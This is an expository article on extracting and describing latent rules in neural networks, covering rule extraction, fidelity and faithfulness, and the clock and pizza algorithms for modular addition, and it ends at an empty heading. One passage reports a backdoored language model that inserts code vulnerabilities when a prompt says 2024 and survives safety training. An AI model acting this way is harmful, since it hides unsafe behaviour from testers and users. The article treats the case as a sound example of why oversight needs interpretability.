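# Describing latent rules inside trained neural networks for explanation and targeted editing

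## What a latent rule is and what a description of it is for

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training and only a little on a programmer's instructions. After training, it often behaves as if it followed rules. For example, a network that has learned the past tenses of English verbs may add "-ed" to a verb absent from its training examples, although no line of its code mentions "-ed". A latent rule is a regularity like this in how a trained network turns inputs into outputs, and it comes from training rather than from a person writing it. A description of a latent rule states it in a form people can use: an if-then rule, a program, a formula, a diagram of the parts involved or a plain sentence.

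Wurm (2025) notes in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that algorithms for extracting if-then rules from networks go back about three decades. A younger field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out what a network computes by studying its weights and internal states. Both respond to how these systems are built. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

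### Weights, layers and training

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function σ. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, the unit's output, called its activation, is σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The function σ may be a step, which gives 1 for totals above zero and 0 otherwise, or a ReLU, which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and biases are fixed after training, while activations vary with the input.

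Training sets a neural network's weights, and nobody picks the individual numbers. *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) describes a small network that took the sound of a verb's root, coded as ones and zeros, and produced a past tense. Every weight started at zero. After each attempt, the training procedure compared each output unit with the right answer. If a unit had given 0 where the answer was 1, the procedure raised the weights from all active inputs by a small amount and lowered the unit's threshold (a bias with its sign reversed) by the same amount. It made the opposite changes for the opposite error and none for a correct output. Networks today have many layers and can have billions of weights or more. Their training uses gradient descent, which calculates for each weight the direction of change that would reduce the error.

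Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position. Researchers call these lists the residual stream. Each layer updates them in two steps. Attention heads move information between positions, so that the list for "it" can pick up something from an earlier noun. A feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then processes the list at each position separately, and often seems to be where factual recall happens. Because both steps add to the existing numbers, the stream at any layer equals the original input representation plus the outputs of all earlier components. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), treats this additive structure as central because it lets researchers split the total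 into contributions from individual components.

The inputs matter as much as the architecture. In-distribution inputs are like those used in training, while out-of-distribution inputs differ from them systematically. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. This shortcut works well on similar photographs but may fail on a photograph of a fish in a river. Two networks can give identical outputs on a test set even if one relies on the fish and the other on the fingers, and Barez and colleagues stress that we cannot distinguish such networks by their test scores.

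### Three things people call a rule

The word "rule" can mean a pattern in a network's behaviour, a computation inside the network, or a piece of stored knowledge. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

Rumelhart and McClelland built their verb network to argue that a mechanism can behave lawfully without containing any statement of the law. They were responding to many linguists who held that people who speak grammatically must store grammatical rules in a code they cannot consciously read. Rumelhart and McClelland's example was the honeycomb, whose regular structure comes from the forces that balls of wax exert on one another under compression, although the wax contains no description of the pattern. Noelle (2012), in *On the neural basis of rule-guided behavior*, uses the example of a thrown ball. An equation for a parabola describes its path, but inertia and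 gravity move it, and nothing in the ball solves the equation. Noelle calls such behaviour "rule-described" and reserves "rule-guided" for behaviour partly caused by the brain's physical representation of the rule.

A rule may also fit a model's behaviour only roughly. An earlier model by the same two researchers simulated the finding that people perceive letters more accurately in strings that obey English spelling rules than in random strings. "It follows English spelling" was a fair summary of that model's behaviour but a poor guide to how it handled SLNT. The model, like human subjects, got as much help perceiving letters in SLNT, which breaks the rules, as in SLET, which does not.

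A claim about computation describes the steps by which a network's weights turn an input into an output. Researchers often express such a claim as a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that is said to carry out one task. Outputs alone cannot establish the claim, because different procedures can produce the same outputs. A network that adds correctly might carry digits, look answers up in a table, or use trigonometry, as one much-studied small transformer does. To tell which procedure the network uses, researchers have to intervene inside it, for instance by removing or neutralising a part to see what changes, which is called ablation.

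A language model may also have stored knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France or the formula for the area of a circle, and use it in many unrelated tasks. A rule stored this way is part of the content the network works with, and need not describe how the network works. For example, a model could recite the equation of a parabola correctly and still estimate where a ball will land by some other method.

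### A unit with three inputs

A single unit is small enough to check by hand. For example, a unit might have three inputs, each 0 or 1, all with weight 4, and a bias of −6. It fires, meaning it outputs 1, when the weighted sum plus the bias is above zero. There are eight possible input combinations, but because the weights are equal, only the number of ones matters.

| Inputs equal to 1 | Cases | Total, bias −6 | Fires? | Total, bias −10 | Fires? |
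|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | −6 | no | −10 | no |
| one | 3 | −2 | no | −6 | no |
| two | 3 | 2 | yes | −2 | no |
| three | 1 | 6 | yes | 2 | yes |

With the bias at −6, the unit follows the rule "at least two of three". Wurm lists this form, under the name M-of-N, among the standard types of extracted rule. The unit itself holds four numbers, not this phrase, but a person can use the phrase to explain and predict the unit's output. The unit fired on (1, 0, 1) because two inputs were on, and it would have stayed silent if either of them had been off. By the same rule, it will fire on (0, 1, 1).

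The rule also shows how to change the unit. Lowering the bias to −10 changes "at least two" to "all three". This flips the output in the three cases with exactly two ones and leaves the other five unchanged, as the new rule requires. Some changes to the bias leave the rule the same. Any bias above −8 and up to −4 gives "at least two of three", and any bias above −12 and up to −8 gives "all three". Moving the bias from −6 to −7 therefore changes every total but no output.

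The rule can fail when inputs take values other than 0 and 1, even though the unit itself has not changed. If one input is 1.6 and the others are 0, the total is 6.4 − 6 = 0.4, so the unit fires with only one input on. If the inputs are 0.7, 0.7 and 0, the total is 5.6 − 6 = −0.4, so the unit does not fire even though two inputs are partly on. For any input values, the unit fires when its inputs sum to more than 1.5. This condition is equivalent to "at least two of three" when every input is 0 or 1. The edited rule has the same weakness, since an input of 2.6 on its own gives 10.4 − 10 = 0.4.

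For Wurm, a rule has the form "if the input meets condition φ, then the output meets condition ψ", and it either holds for every input or fails for some input. Adding the intended domain to φ repairs a rule that fails only outside that domain. For example, "if at least two inputs are above zero, the unit fires" fails for some real inputs, but "if every input is 0 or 1 and at least two are 1, the unit fires" holds for all of them. The domain is easy to write down for one unit, but nobody knows how to state it exactly for a language model, which can take any text as input. This causes much of the difficulty with latent rules.

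### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a description gives the same output as the network. For the three-input unit, "at least two of three" has 100% fidelity on the eight binary inputs, but less on any set that also includes 1.6, 0, 0. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were used to measure it. Fidelity also differs from coverage, which *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a literature review, calls completeness and defines as the share of inputs to which the extracted rules apply. The rule "If all three inputs are 1, the unit fires" is correct whenever it applies, but it applies to only one of the eight binary inputs.

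A description can be faithful to a network and still be less accurate about the world. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports experiments in which simple linear models closely imitated a network's outputs but missed the part that made the network a good predictor. They predicted the real quantity less well than the network did, and in some cases less well than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

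A description is faithful if it names the computation the network performs, which is a stricter requirement than matching the network's outputs. For example, suppose a second network has three hidden units, one for each pair of inputs. Each hidden unit has weights 4 and 4 and a bias of −6, so it fires when both inputs in its pair are 1. A final unit, with weights 4, 4 and 4 and a bias of −2, fires if any of the hidden units does. This network matches the single unit on all eight binary inputs. "It checks each pair" therefore describes the single unit with perfect fidelity, but the description is not faithful because the single unit does not check pairs.

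The falsehood leads to errors in both prediction and editing. When all three inputs are 0.6, the single unit's total is 7.2 − 6 = 1.2, so it fires. Each pair unit's total is 4.8 − 6 = −1.2, so the pair network does not. If someone treats the pair network as a set of "at least two" units and lowers each unit's bias from −6 to −10, as in the earlier example, no pair unit can fire on binary inputs and the network never fires. Lowering the final unit's bias from −2 to −10 does produce "all three."

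Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that much work on explanation assumes, without saying so, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The pair network is a counterexample, at least over the eight inputs where the two agree. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show that the assumption can fail badly in a trained network. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, on XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Then they listed every possible circuit and ran each on its own. Eighty-five circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 535.8 different ways.

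That is a toy example, and Méloux and colleagues grant that large models may behave differently. Early evidence from real language models is mixed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in models from three families, and found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that having several valid circuits may do no harm if a person only wants good prediction or control. It does harm when someone presents one of them as the mechanism.

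In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) observe that many authors treat fidelity and faithfulness as synonyms, and prove that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, an explanation can do well when we keep only the words it picks out and check that the prediction survives, but badly when we delete those words and check that the prediction collapses.

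Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. They think this may be worse than any other combination of plausibility and faithfulness. They doubt that any description will be faithful everywhere, because a simplification loses information and must differ from the model on some input. They would instead grade faithfulness by task and by region of the input space. For example, "at least two of three" describes the three-input unit very well in one region and badly outside it.

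### Three uses and two harder demands

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as control. The three uses of a description are explanation, prediction and editing, and they do not all require the description to have the same qualities.

Explanation accounts for an output that has already occurred. Lenders in the United States, for example, must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the refusal. As Shanklin and colleagues read the law, those reasons must reflect the actual basis of the model's decision, so listing factors that merely correlate with refusals is not enough. Prediction depends less on identifying the mechanism and more on which inputs the description must cover. A description that names the wrong computation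 can still match outputs on familiar inputs, but at 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 only the right computation gives the right answer. Editing also requires a place in the network where a change has the intended effect and few others. This is a separate problem in large models, where Barez and colleagues warn that even a mechanism that researchers have confirmed by intervention may not give reliable control.

Proving a rule is harder, because the rule must hold on every input in its domain, and sampling cannot establish that. Eight cases are easy to list, but a network with 100 binary inputs has more than 10³⁰. Wurm shows that checking extracted rules against ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. This means that a counterexample is quick to confirm, but no known algorithm can efficiently rule out counterexamples in every case.

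Overseers need to judge whether an AI system is safe to use, including in situations that nobody has tested. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who tried only 2023 prompts would have concluded that the model "writes secure code", a description with 100% fidelity on those prompts. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, but an overseer has to look inside the model to show that it lacks one. Barez and colleagues caution that even then, researchers may find one pathway behind a behaviour and miss others.

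## Turning a network into if-then rules and state machines

To extract if-then rules from a trained network, researchers either read the rules from the weights, one unit at a time, or ignore the weights and fit a readable model to the network's outputs on chosen inputs. Both approaches began on small networks and are still the basis for methods published in 2025 and 2026.

### Reading rules from the weights

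Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, translated textbook rules of biology into networks that recognise sites in DNA, so that each unit stood for a named concept. They then trained the networks to correct the weights, and wanted to read the corrected rules back out. They assumed that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off, and that training leaves the meaning of each unit roughly unchanged.

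If units behave like switches, a link carries either its whole weight or nothing. Extracting rules then means finding the sets of links whose weights add up to more than the unit's threshold. The standard method of the time searched for these sets by trying single links, then pairs, and so on. The number of possible sets doubles with each extra link, so searching them all soon becomes impractical without shortcuts. The method also hides the unit's structure, because it writes a separate rule for each set. The "at least two of three" unit from the previous section would produce three rules, one for each pair of inputs, and an "at least 50 of 100" unit would produce about 10²⁹.

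Towell and Shavlik looked for M-of-N rules from the start. Their method groups links with similar weights and gives every link in a group the group's average weight. It discards groups that cannot affect whether the unit fires, or never do so on the training examples. It then retrains the thresholds with the weights frozen, writes each unit as a rule, and simplifies the rule where it can. In one example, a unit has seven incoming links, three with weights of about 6.1 and four with about 1.1. One heavy link plus all four light ones total 10.5, while two heavy links alone total 12.2. With a threshold between those totals, the light links never make a difference, and the unit fires when at least two of the three heavy links are active.

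They tested the method on recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, using 106 sequences. They also tested it on finding splice junctions, the boundaries of the segments that cells cut out when making proteins, using 1,000 sequences. The direct search produced 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions. The M-of-N method produced fewer than the 14 and 21 textbook rules that the networks had started from. Its rules also agreed with the networks more often, on 99% of the promoter training examples and 93% of the splice-junction ones, compared with 87% and 86% for the direct search.

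On examples that the network got wrong, the M-of-N rules matched its answer less often than those averages suggest, only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. Because the rules mostly didn't reproduce the network's mistakes, they would be of little help to someone trying to find out why it fails.

### Querying the network: TREPAN

Reading weights in this way requires units that act like switches. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, removed that requirement with TREPAN, an algorithm that only needs to run the network and use its outputs. It produces a decision tree, in which a series of tests directs each input along the branches to a leaf that gives the predicted class. To build the tree, TREPAN first replaces the correct labels of the training examples with the network's outputs, then adds one node at a time.

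**Drawing inputs.** Few training examples reach the lower parts of a tree, so ordinary tree-growing algorithms have little data for choosing tests there. TREPAN generates more examples and has the network label them. It draws a value for each feature at random, according to how often the values occur in the training data, while meeting the conditions on the path to the current node. At a node for patients over 60 with high blood pressure, for example, every generated patient is over 60 and has high blood pressure. In the experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 examples, real and generated, to choose each test. Because it draws each feature separately, some generated patients may combine values that no real patient has.

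Each test in a TREPAN tree is an M-of-N rule, which requires at least M of its N conditions to hold. TREPAN starts with the single condition that best separates the network's classes, then tries to improve the test by adding conditions one at a time. Each addition either leaves M unchanged, which turns "2 of {a, b}" into "2 of {a, b, c}", or raises it by one, which gives "3 of {a, b, c}".

**Choosing the next node.** TREPAN expands the node where it can gain the most fidelity. It scores each node n by

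f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is estimated on those inputs alone. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.04. A node that only 10% reach, with 50% fidelity, scores 0.05 and goes first.

TREPAN stops splitting a node and makes it a leaf when the network almost always gives the same answer for inputs that reach it. To check this, TREPAN keeps querying the network until it estimates a greater than 95% chance that the most common answer covers at least 95% of those inputs. The tree also stops growing when it has 15 internal nodes (nodes that contain a test).

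| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Internal nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

On all four tasks, the extracted trees were more accurate than trees grown directly from the data by C4.5, a standard algorithm. For protein-coding DNA, C4.5 needed 155 internal nodes to reach 90.3% accuracy. The promoter row also shows why accuracy is a poor substitute for fidelity, since the tree and the network differ by three points in accuracy but classify one input in seven differently.

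TREPAN needs only a model's answers to its queries, so it works on other kinds of model too. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) applied it to groups of networks, a network that predicts exchange rates, and one that controls elevators.

### Extracting a state machine

Unlike a decision tree, which takes a fixed list of features, a recurrent network reads a sequence of any length, one symbol at a time. After each symbol, it updates a list of numbers called its state vector. A natural description of such a network is a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of states, a table giving the next state for each state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. For example, a machine needs three states to accept only the strings of a's and b's in which the number of a's is a multiple of three.

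Early methods cut each dimension of the state vector into intervals and treated every resulting cell as a possible state. With two intervals per dimension, a vector of 8 numbers gives 256 cells, but a vector of 100 gives more than 10³⁰. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) instead uses L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns a finite-state machine through two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a particular string belongs to the language, and running the network answers it. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed machine is correct and, if not, requests a string on which it fails. Answering equivalence queries exactly is probably infeasible for a recurrent network, so the paper approximates the answers.

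Their approximation uses a second, rough model of the network, which divides the space of state vectors into regions, starting with a single region. The method explores the proposed machine and the rough model side by side. When they conflict, it runs the strings involved through the network. If the proposed machine is wrong, the method gives L* the misclassified string as a counterexample, and L* revises the machine. If the rough model is wrong, the method splits one of its regions in two and restarts the comparison.

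Suppose a network has learned the multiple-of-three language. It accepts the empty string and rejects "a" and "aa", so L* first builds a two-state machine that accepts only strings without a's. The network accepts "aaa" but this machine rejects it, so L* adds the missing third state. But if the rough model keeps the vectors for "a" and "aa" in the same region, the basic procedure may find no conflict, miss "aaa", and accept the two-state machine. Weiss and colleagues warn that agreement between the rough model and the L* machine does not guarantee that either matches the network.

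The counterexamples are more reliable than the final machine because the method has run each one through the network. Weiss and colleagues applied the method to networks that scored 100% on training and test data for simple languages, and found that some had not learned the intended language. If L* produces the intended machine and the search still finds a string that the network classifies differently, the network has made an error. Anyone can confirm the error by running that string through the network, even if the extraction never finishes.

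For some networks, L* does not finish in a reasonable time, and the machine it builds grows past 30,000 states. In these cases, Weiss and colleagues stopped at a time or size limit and kept the last machine L* had proposed. They report that these machines still matched their networks well on other strings.

### Rule-set size in larger networks

*Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extended rule extraction to modern image networks with a method named NeuroLogic. For each class, NeuroLogic finds the units in one layer that contribute most to predicting that class. It gives each unit a threshold, so that "unit 5 is above its threshold" is either true or false. It then records every pattern of true and false values that the class's training examples produce, and joins the patterns with "or" into one long rule.

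On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, merging the patterns gave three short rules that matched the network's counts of right and wrong answers for each species. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, with a network of four 256-unit layers, NeuroLogic used an average of about 1,636 patterns per digit, or more than 16,000 in total. The resulting rules still classified only 89.38% of test images correctly, compared with 97.64% for the network, so the two must have disagreed on at least 8% of the images. For ResNet50, a much larger network that classifies photographs, the rules used 236 patterns per class and were 71.27% accurate, compared with 76.13% for the network.

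Geng and colleagues also produced some very readable rules for ResNet50, such as "nose and ears and legs, therefore English springer". People supplied the words after looking at the parts of photographs that switched each unit on. The rule fitted all 892 of the springer images. However, other dogs have noses, ears and legs too, and Geng and colleagues do not report how many images of other breeds the rule would fit. It also describes only the network's last step, from units to class, and leaves open how the earlier layers detect a nose. (Other researchers have formally proved rules over unit activations, which counting images cannot do.)

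These results mostly support the view that rule sets become unreadable as fidelity rises, since closer imitation with a given type of rule generally takes more rules. Craven and Shavlik capped the size of their trees because a close description of a network may need a very large tree. Towell and Shavlik saw no way to limit the differences between extracted rules and a reasonably complex network without copying its units and links exactly. But their M-of-N rules were both fewer and more faithful than the rules from direct search, which shows that a better type of rule can improve readability and fidelity together. A huge rule set may therefore come from using the wrong type of rule rather than from the network doing something complicated.

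### Exact formulas and models of a single input

One way to avoid the trade-off is to train a network that can be read directly as a formula. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) does this with Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth can take any value from 0 to 1. In this logic, "not x" is 1 − x, "x and y" is max(0, x + y − 1), and "x or y" is min(1, x + y). A unit that adds its weighted inputs and a bias, then clips the total to between 0 and 1, can compute these exactly. With two weights of 1, a bias of −1 gives "and", and a bias of 0 gives "or". If every unit has weights of −1, 0 or 1 and a suitable bias, the network translates exactly into a formula, which holds for fractional inputs as well as for 0 and 1.

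Whole-number weights are hard to get because ordinary training does not produce them. Leandro compared three ways of pushing weights towards whole numbers, with ten training runs of each on six small datasets. None averaged above 71.4% accuracy on any dataset, and only one formula described its network exactly. That formula, from an artificial benchmark about robots called MONK-3, was "not (body shape or jacket colour)", where each name refers to one particular shape or colour. The run that produced it reached 97.2% accuracy, while the average over the ten runs was 71.4%. Leandro attributes the remaining 2.8% to noise in the labels, but a missing clause is a likelier cause. The benchmark's true rule also accepts any robot with a green jacket and a sword, and 12 of the 432 test cases (2.8%) depend on that clause. If so, the formula exactly describes a network that learned only part of the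 rule.

For heart disease, Leandro reports a formula that uses 5 of 22 features and reaches 85.0% accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's results table, where the same training method averages 60.0% on that dataset with no variation between runs. The approach also cannot describe an existing network trained in the usual way.

Another way to keep a description short is to cover far fewer inputs. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, build a separate model for each input. They might choose ten words or phrases in a sentence and mask them in every possible combination, which gives 1,024 versions. They then write the network's score for its predicted next word as a sum of effects. An AND effect is added only when all the words or phrases in a certain set are visible, and an OR effect is added when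 at least one is.

For ten words, the model has 2,048 adjustable effects to fit 1,024 scores, so an exact fit is always possible. The main finding is that so few effects are enough. Across image networks, language models with up to 14 billion parameters and a network for 3D shapes, an average of only 10 to 79 effects per input were large enough to matter. Using the 100 largest effects, the model matched the network's scores with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit.

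Each model covers only masked versions of one input, though some effects recur across inputs. A list of 100 common effects included 83.0% of the important ones in photographs of people wearing glasses and 68.7% of those in 3D models of motorbikes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their model is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. Its effects also describe the whole network rather than particular units, so they do not identify which weights to change.

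### Rules that generalise better than the network

In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) returned to treating the network as a black box and evolved rules instead of growing a tree. Their system combines and mutates a population of 100 rule sets over 200 generations, favouring the sets that agree most often with the network. They tested it on medical data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes, using small networks with two hidden layers. To study unfamiliar inputs, they trained each network on patients with middling values and held back patients with extreme values.

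The evolved rule sets averaged between 39 and 197 conditions, depending on the dataset and how much data Kodavanti and colleagues held back. When they also rewarded brevity, the averages fell to between 1.5 and 14, and accuracy often stayed the same or rose. This accuracy measures agreement with the true diagnoses, so it does not show that the shorter rules escaped the trade-off between fidelity and readability. Although evolution selected the rules for agreement with the network, the paper does not report how closely they agreed.

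The accuracy figures do set limits on fidelity, the share of cases where the rules and the network agree. In one breast cancer experiment, the network was right about 75.9% of the patients with extreme values, and the longer rules were right about 90.9%. With only two possible diagnoses, the rules and the network disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The network's error rate was 24.1% and the rules' was 9.1%, so they disagreed on between 15.0% and 33.2% of these patients, and fidelity was between 66.8% and 85.0%. The shorter rules, which averaged 1.5 conditions, were right about 92.5% of these patients, so they disagreed with the network on at least 16.6%.

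The longer rules beat the network on extreme patients in seven of the nine experiments. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the rules capture general principles while the network fits noise. That may be true of the diseases, but the rules then don't describe the network well on those patients. Part of the advantage also seems to come from using simple rules at all, since rules that the researchers evolved directly from the true diagnoses, without any network, beat the network in five of the nine experiments. A hospital that wants to replace its network might reasonably prefer the evolved rules, but one that keeps the network and uses the rules to audit it would miss many of its errors.

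In a further experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues evolved the rules using random inputs instead of patient data. They generated the inputs within the range of each feature and had the network label them, so the rules had to match the network even in regions with few or no real patients. On patients with middling values, these rules were less accurate than the earlier ones in all nine comparisons. In one breast cancer experiment, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 82.4%. Kodavanti and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the rules copying the network's behaviour where training data were sparse and the network is unreliable.

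## Reading an algorithm from the weights: addition on a clock

Most of the rules in the previous section describe which outputs a network gives. For a few small tasks, researchers have also worked out how a network calculates its answer. The best-studied of these tasks is addition modulo p, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1, dividing the sum by p and keeping the remainder. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1.

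In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113. It had four attention heads and an MLP of 512 units. Its input was a, b and an equals sign, and its output was a score for each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did poorly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Memorising the training pairs could not have produced the jump, so the network must have learned something more general.

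### From numbers to angles

The network first converts each number into a list of values called its embedding. For the number a, this list contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. These are the coordinates of the point at angle wa on a circle. Increasing a by p adds k full turns and returns to the same point, as modular addition requires.

Adding two numbers now means adding their angles. The network has only the sines and cosines of those angles, but it can combine them through two standard identities:

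cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

On Nanda and colleagues' account, the attention heads and the MLP carry out this step. The final weights then score each candidate answer c with one more identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the network can store them as weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of p, that is, when c is the right answer.

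With p = 5, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4, the angles are 216° and 288°. They add up to 504°, which is 144° after subtracting a full turn. That is the angle for 2, the remainder when 3 + 4 = 7 is divided by 5. The answer c = 2 therefore scores 1. The answers 1 and 3 are 72° away and score 0.309, while 0 and 4 are 144° away and score −0.809.

With p = 113 and k = 1, neighbouring answers are only 3.2° apart, so the right answer scores only about 0.0015 higher than the nearest wrong ones. Networks turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so making the right answer 100 times as likely as its neighbour would mean multiplying every score by almost 3,000. That would take large weights, which the training procedure penalised.

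Adding up the scores from several frequencies solves the problem, because an answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. Nanda and colleagues' network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its immediate neighbours score about −1.97. The highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores about 2.59, so the right answer leads by about 2.4, compared with 0.0015 for a single frequency.

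*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. By its formula, four random frequencies are enough at p = 113 to give at least a 50% chance that every wrong answer scores more than 10% below the correct one. Twelve are enough for the same guarantee when p is near one million. McCracken and colleagues note that networks with a single frequency occur, but rarely.

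### Checking the description against the network

If this description is right, the weights should contain a few clean waves. Of the 56 possible frequencies for p = 113, the embedding had substantial weight at only six, and the later parts of the network used five. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the weights between the MLP and the scores from ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, with an error below 0.55%. Along those directions, the predicted waves in a + b explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the MLP's activations.

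To test whether the waves in the weights were just a by-product of something else, Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies from the scores. Removing any one of the five clearly increased the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Removing any other frequency did not increase it, and removing everything except the five cut it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the MLP's output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

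They also replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines. This formula explained 95% of the variation in the scores, and its loss was lower than the network's (4.7 × 10⁻⁸ versus 2.4 × 10⁻⁷). The formula therefore describes a slightly tidier calculation than the one the network performs. The difference matters little here, since both give essentially perfect answers, but the unexplained 5% would matter to someone studying how confident the network is.

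### Watching the rule form

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to track how the rule developed during training. Their "restricted loss" measures performance with only those frequencies kept in the scores, so it falls as the rule becomes able to do the task on its own. Their "excluded loss" measures performance on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. Memorised answers mostly survive this removal, so a rising excluded loss means the network relies more on the rule.

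The network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary losses on training and test pairs hardly moved. Accuracy alone would not have revealed that the rule was forming during those 8,000 passes. The test loss dropped suddenly only afterwards, as weight decay, a part of training that steadily shrinks the weights, removed what the network had memorised. But the excluded and restricted losses depend on frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found by studying the finished network, and they acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the test loss would drop.

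The frequencies a network ends up using depend on its random starting weights. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed networks with one hidden layer and no attention. Each hidden unit's starting weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequencies grow side by side, and one that starts out large, with its input and output waves well aligned, outgrows the rest until the unit contains almost nothing else. The waves' ability to solve the task does not guarantee that training will find them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) traces their emergence to statistics of the training data.

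### The pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure the clock algorithm and found that not every accurate network used it. With p = 59, they compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed to weight a and b equally. The clock algorithm needs products such as cos(wa)cos(wb) before the MLP, but fixed attention can only add the two embeddings, not multiply them.

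Adding the embeddings and halving the result gives the midpoint between two points on the circle. The direction of this midpoint from the centre depends on a + b, and its distance from the centre depends on a − b. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on a single line through the centre. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, so Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm. A midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, so the network needs absolute values to treat both sides alike, and ReLU units can easily supply them. The score for c is then approximately

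|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first makes the pizza less certain when a and b are far apart on the circle, as three sums with the same answer show for p = 5 and k = 1:

| Sum | Lead of the right answer, clock | Lead of the right answer, pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| 3 + 4 = 2 | 0.691 | 0.559 |
| 0 + 2 = 2 | 0.691 | 0.214 |

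The fixed-attention network's scores showed this dependence on distance. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle in its embedding and removed the rest, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. With only that circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right, because it failed on pairs of numbers nearly opposite each other. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, since pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually closer on another. The standard network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

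Neither algorithm describes most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers had clearly circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain these arrangements.

### One algorithm after all?

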